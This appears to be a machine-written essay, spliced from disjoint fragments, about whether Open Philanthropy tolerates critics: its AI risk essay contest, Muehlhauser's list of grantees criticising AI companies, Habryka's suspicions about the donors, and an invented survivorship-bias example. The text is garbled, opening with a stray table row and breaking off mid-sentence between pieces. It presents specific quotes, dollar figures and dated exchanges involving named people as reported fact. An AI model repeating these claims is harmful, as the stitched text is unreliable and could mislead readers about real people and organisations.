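| $25,000 | *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, by Alex Bates | Forecasts built from single best guesses hide how low the risk may be |

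The essay on markets used interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. If many of them stopped saving, borrowers would have to offer higher rates. A simple textbook version of the relationship, which leaves out the chance of dying, is:

interest rate after inflation ≈ impatience + expected economic growth

If impatience adds 1% and expected growth adds 2%, the interest rate is about 3%. If investors expected 30% growth, the top of the range in Cotra's definition of transformative AI, the rate would be about 31%. Actual rates were far lower, so either transformative AI was not close or investors were making an enormous mistake. A critic of the essay could accept this reasoning and conclude that investors were wrong.

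Bates questioned the kind of calculation Carlsmith had used, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps. Suppose a disaster requires two steps, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of happening. Averaging each step first gives 50% × 50%, or 25%. The four possible combinations give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, which also average 25%, but three of the four are below 10%. That difference might matter to a funder, because it may be spending most of its effort on worlds that were fairly safe anyway.

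Most of the winners argued that Open Philanthropy was too worried, or worried for bad reasons. Schukraft cautioned that the judges didn't endorse every argument and had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. A different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners.

The contest doesn't seem to have had much effect. When a reader asked how much Open Philanthropy's views had changed, Schukraft answered that its staff held a range of views and that the winning essays hadn't changed the judges' opinions much. Since the contest had asked for the best challenges, he wasn't surprised that the winners were more skeptical than his colleagues. Other readers wanted to know which arguments had changed someone's mind, and one complained that nobody could use the results without knowing this. Another was upset because the choice of winners made it look as though Open Philanthropy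 was losing interest in the danger just as it became urgent. But its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

Paying for opposing arguments is still some evidence of tolerance, even if the judges were not persuaded. But Open Philanthropy had invited these arguments, set their subject and promised money for the best ones. An entrant risked much less than a grantee who tells the funder, uninvited, that it is doing harm. The contest also asked about AI, so an essay on Open Philanthropy's influence over the field or on Moskovitz's judgment would have been off topic.

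### Criticism of AI companies

Muehlhauser also said in his November statement that several grantees regularly criticized leading AI companies in official communications, as did many senior employees of grantees. He thought such criticism was too rare. A commenter, Michael Dickens, asked for examples of the official criticism and of policies that grantees had supported against the companies' wishes.

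On January 3, 2025, Muehlhauser posted a list of criticisms by Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees, which he called a "convenience sample" collected by a colleague. It had 32 entries, mostly posts by individuals on X. Six were by Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, a research group that had received $50,000 from Open Philanthropy to study how AI systems reach their outputs. Two entries were joint efforts. One was an AI safety index for which several grantees had helped grade companies, and the other was an open letter, signed by several grantees, calling for AI company employees to be free to warn the public about risks.

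Habryka asked about Kelsey Piper, a journalist on the list who worked at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. He had thought Future Perfect wanted to stay financially independent of Open Philanthropy. Two days after posting the list, Muehlhauser confirmed that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect and that his colleague had included Piper and another Future Perfect writer, Sigal Samuel, by mistake. He offered a similar post by Matt Reardon, a grantee, as a substitute.

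The remaining 30 entries support his claim about individual employees better than his claim about official communications. They also don't test how Open Philanthropy treats its own critics, because a grantee who attacked OpenAI was agreeing with Muehlhauser, who might review its next proposal. He had just written that the companies were "creating enormous risks to humanity" and that their precautions were inadequate.

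Anthropic is a partial exception because Moskovitz invested in it and Karnofsky is married to its president. At least one entry, an essay by the researcher Stephen Casper, was about Anthropic's research. A grantee who criticizes Anthropic may annoy people who influence the grantee's funding, though this is still less direct than criticizing those people themselves.

### Does it cost more to criticize the donors?

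Habryka accepted part of Muehlhauser's defense on the day it appeared. In a footnote to his reply, he agreed that Open Philanthropy seemed happy to work with people who were highly critical of it. This went further than Muehlhauser's statement, which was about grantees who disagreed with Open Philanthropy's premises. Habryka's concession is somewhat more credible because he considered the organization harmful and had little reason to flatter it.

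His "honest best guess" was that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could strongly influence whether Open Philanthropy could get a grant paid. Criticizing Open Philanthropy might also reduce a group's chances with Good Ventures, but much less. He thought people needed to know this when deciding how open to be about their opinions.

Habryka gave no example to support his guess, and he had a stake in the matter because Lightcone had lost Good Ventures' support that year. Five days later, Muehlhauser answered several of Habryka's other points but not this one. Muehlhauser said at the start of his reply that he was responding to only a few points, so the omission doesn't confirm the guess.

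The guess is plausible, since a program officer can recommend a critic of Moskovitz but can't make him fund one. Habryka also expected the staff's own assessments to become less accurate wherever the donors had strong opinions, because Open Philanthropy's staff have to stay on good terms with Good Ventures and long disagreements would strain the relationship. A staff member might then sincerely rate a donor's critic lower, without anyone having to veto a grant.

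None of these cases shows whether Moskovitz would keep funding someone who had attacked his motives or politics. Barnett and Sevilla rejected common assumptions about AI risk, FRI published inconvenient forecasts, and the contest winners answered a question about AI. Yudkowsky was harsher, and MIRI still received Moskovitz's $10 million in 2026, but he criticized the staff's forecasting. A useful test would need someone who had attacked Moskovitz personally to then apply for a grant that the staff wanted to make.

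### The critics who don't appear

The surviving cases may also give too favorable a picture because groups that lose their funding tend to shrink, close or stop applying. Imagine 100 grantees who criticize a funder, 80 of them mildly and 20 harshly. The funder renews 90% of the mild critics and 20% of the harsh ones:

mild critics who remain: 80 × 0.90 = 72

harsh critics who remain: 20 × 0.20 = 4

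In an invented example, a funder drops four out of every five people who criticize it harshly, yet 76 critics keep their funding, 72 of them mild. The funder could in good faith name dozens of critics it still funds. The known cases look rather like those 72. Open Philanthropy also partly chose the sample, since it picked the contest winners and Muehlhauser's colleague compiled the list.

People who never speak up are missing from both groups. In December 2024, the commenter titotal wrote under another of Muehlhauser's posts that there was "massive social pressure" among effective altruists to take AI risk seriously, and suspected that some people who privately thought the subject was nonsense would politely call the risk uncertain but worrying. Another commenter, David Mathers, thought believers toned down their fears when talking to outsiders.

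Barnett said he hadn't felt that pressure strongly. He wrote that his arguments had "largely been ignored", but he didn't think anyone had censored or maligned him much. However, he was already willing to defend unpopular opinions under his own name, so his experience may not be typical of the quieter skeptics titotal had in mind.
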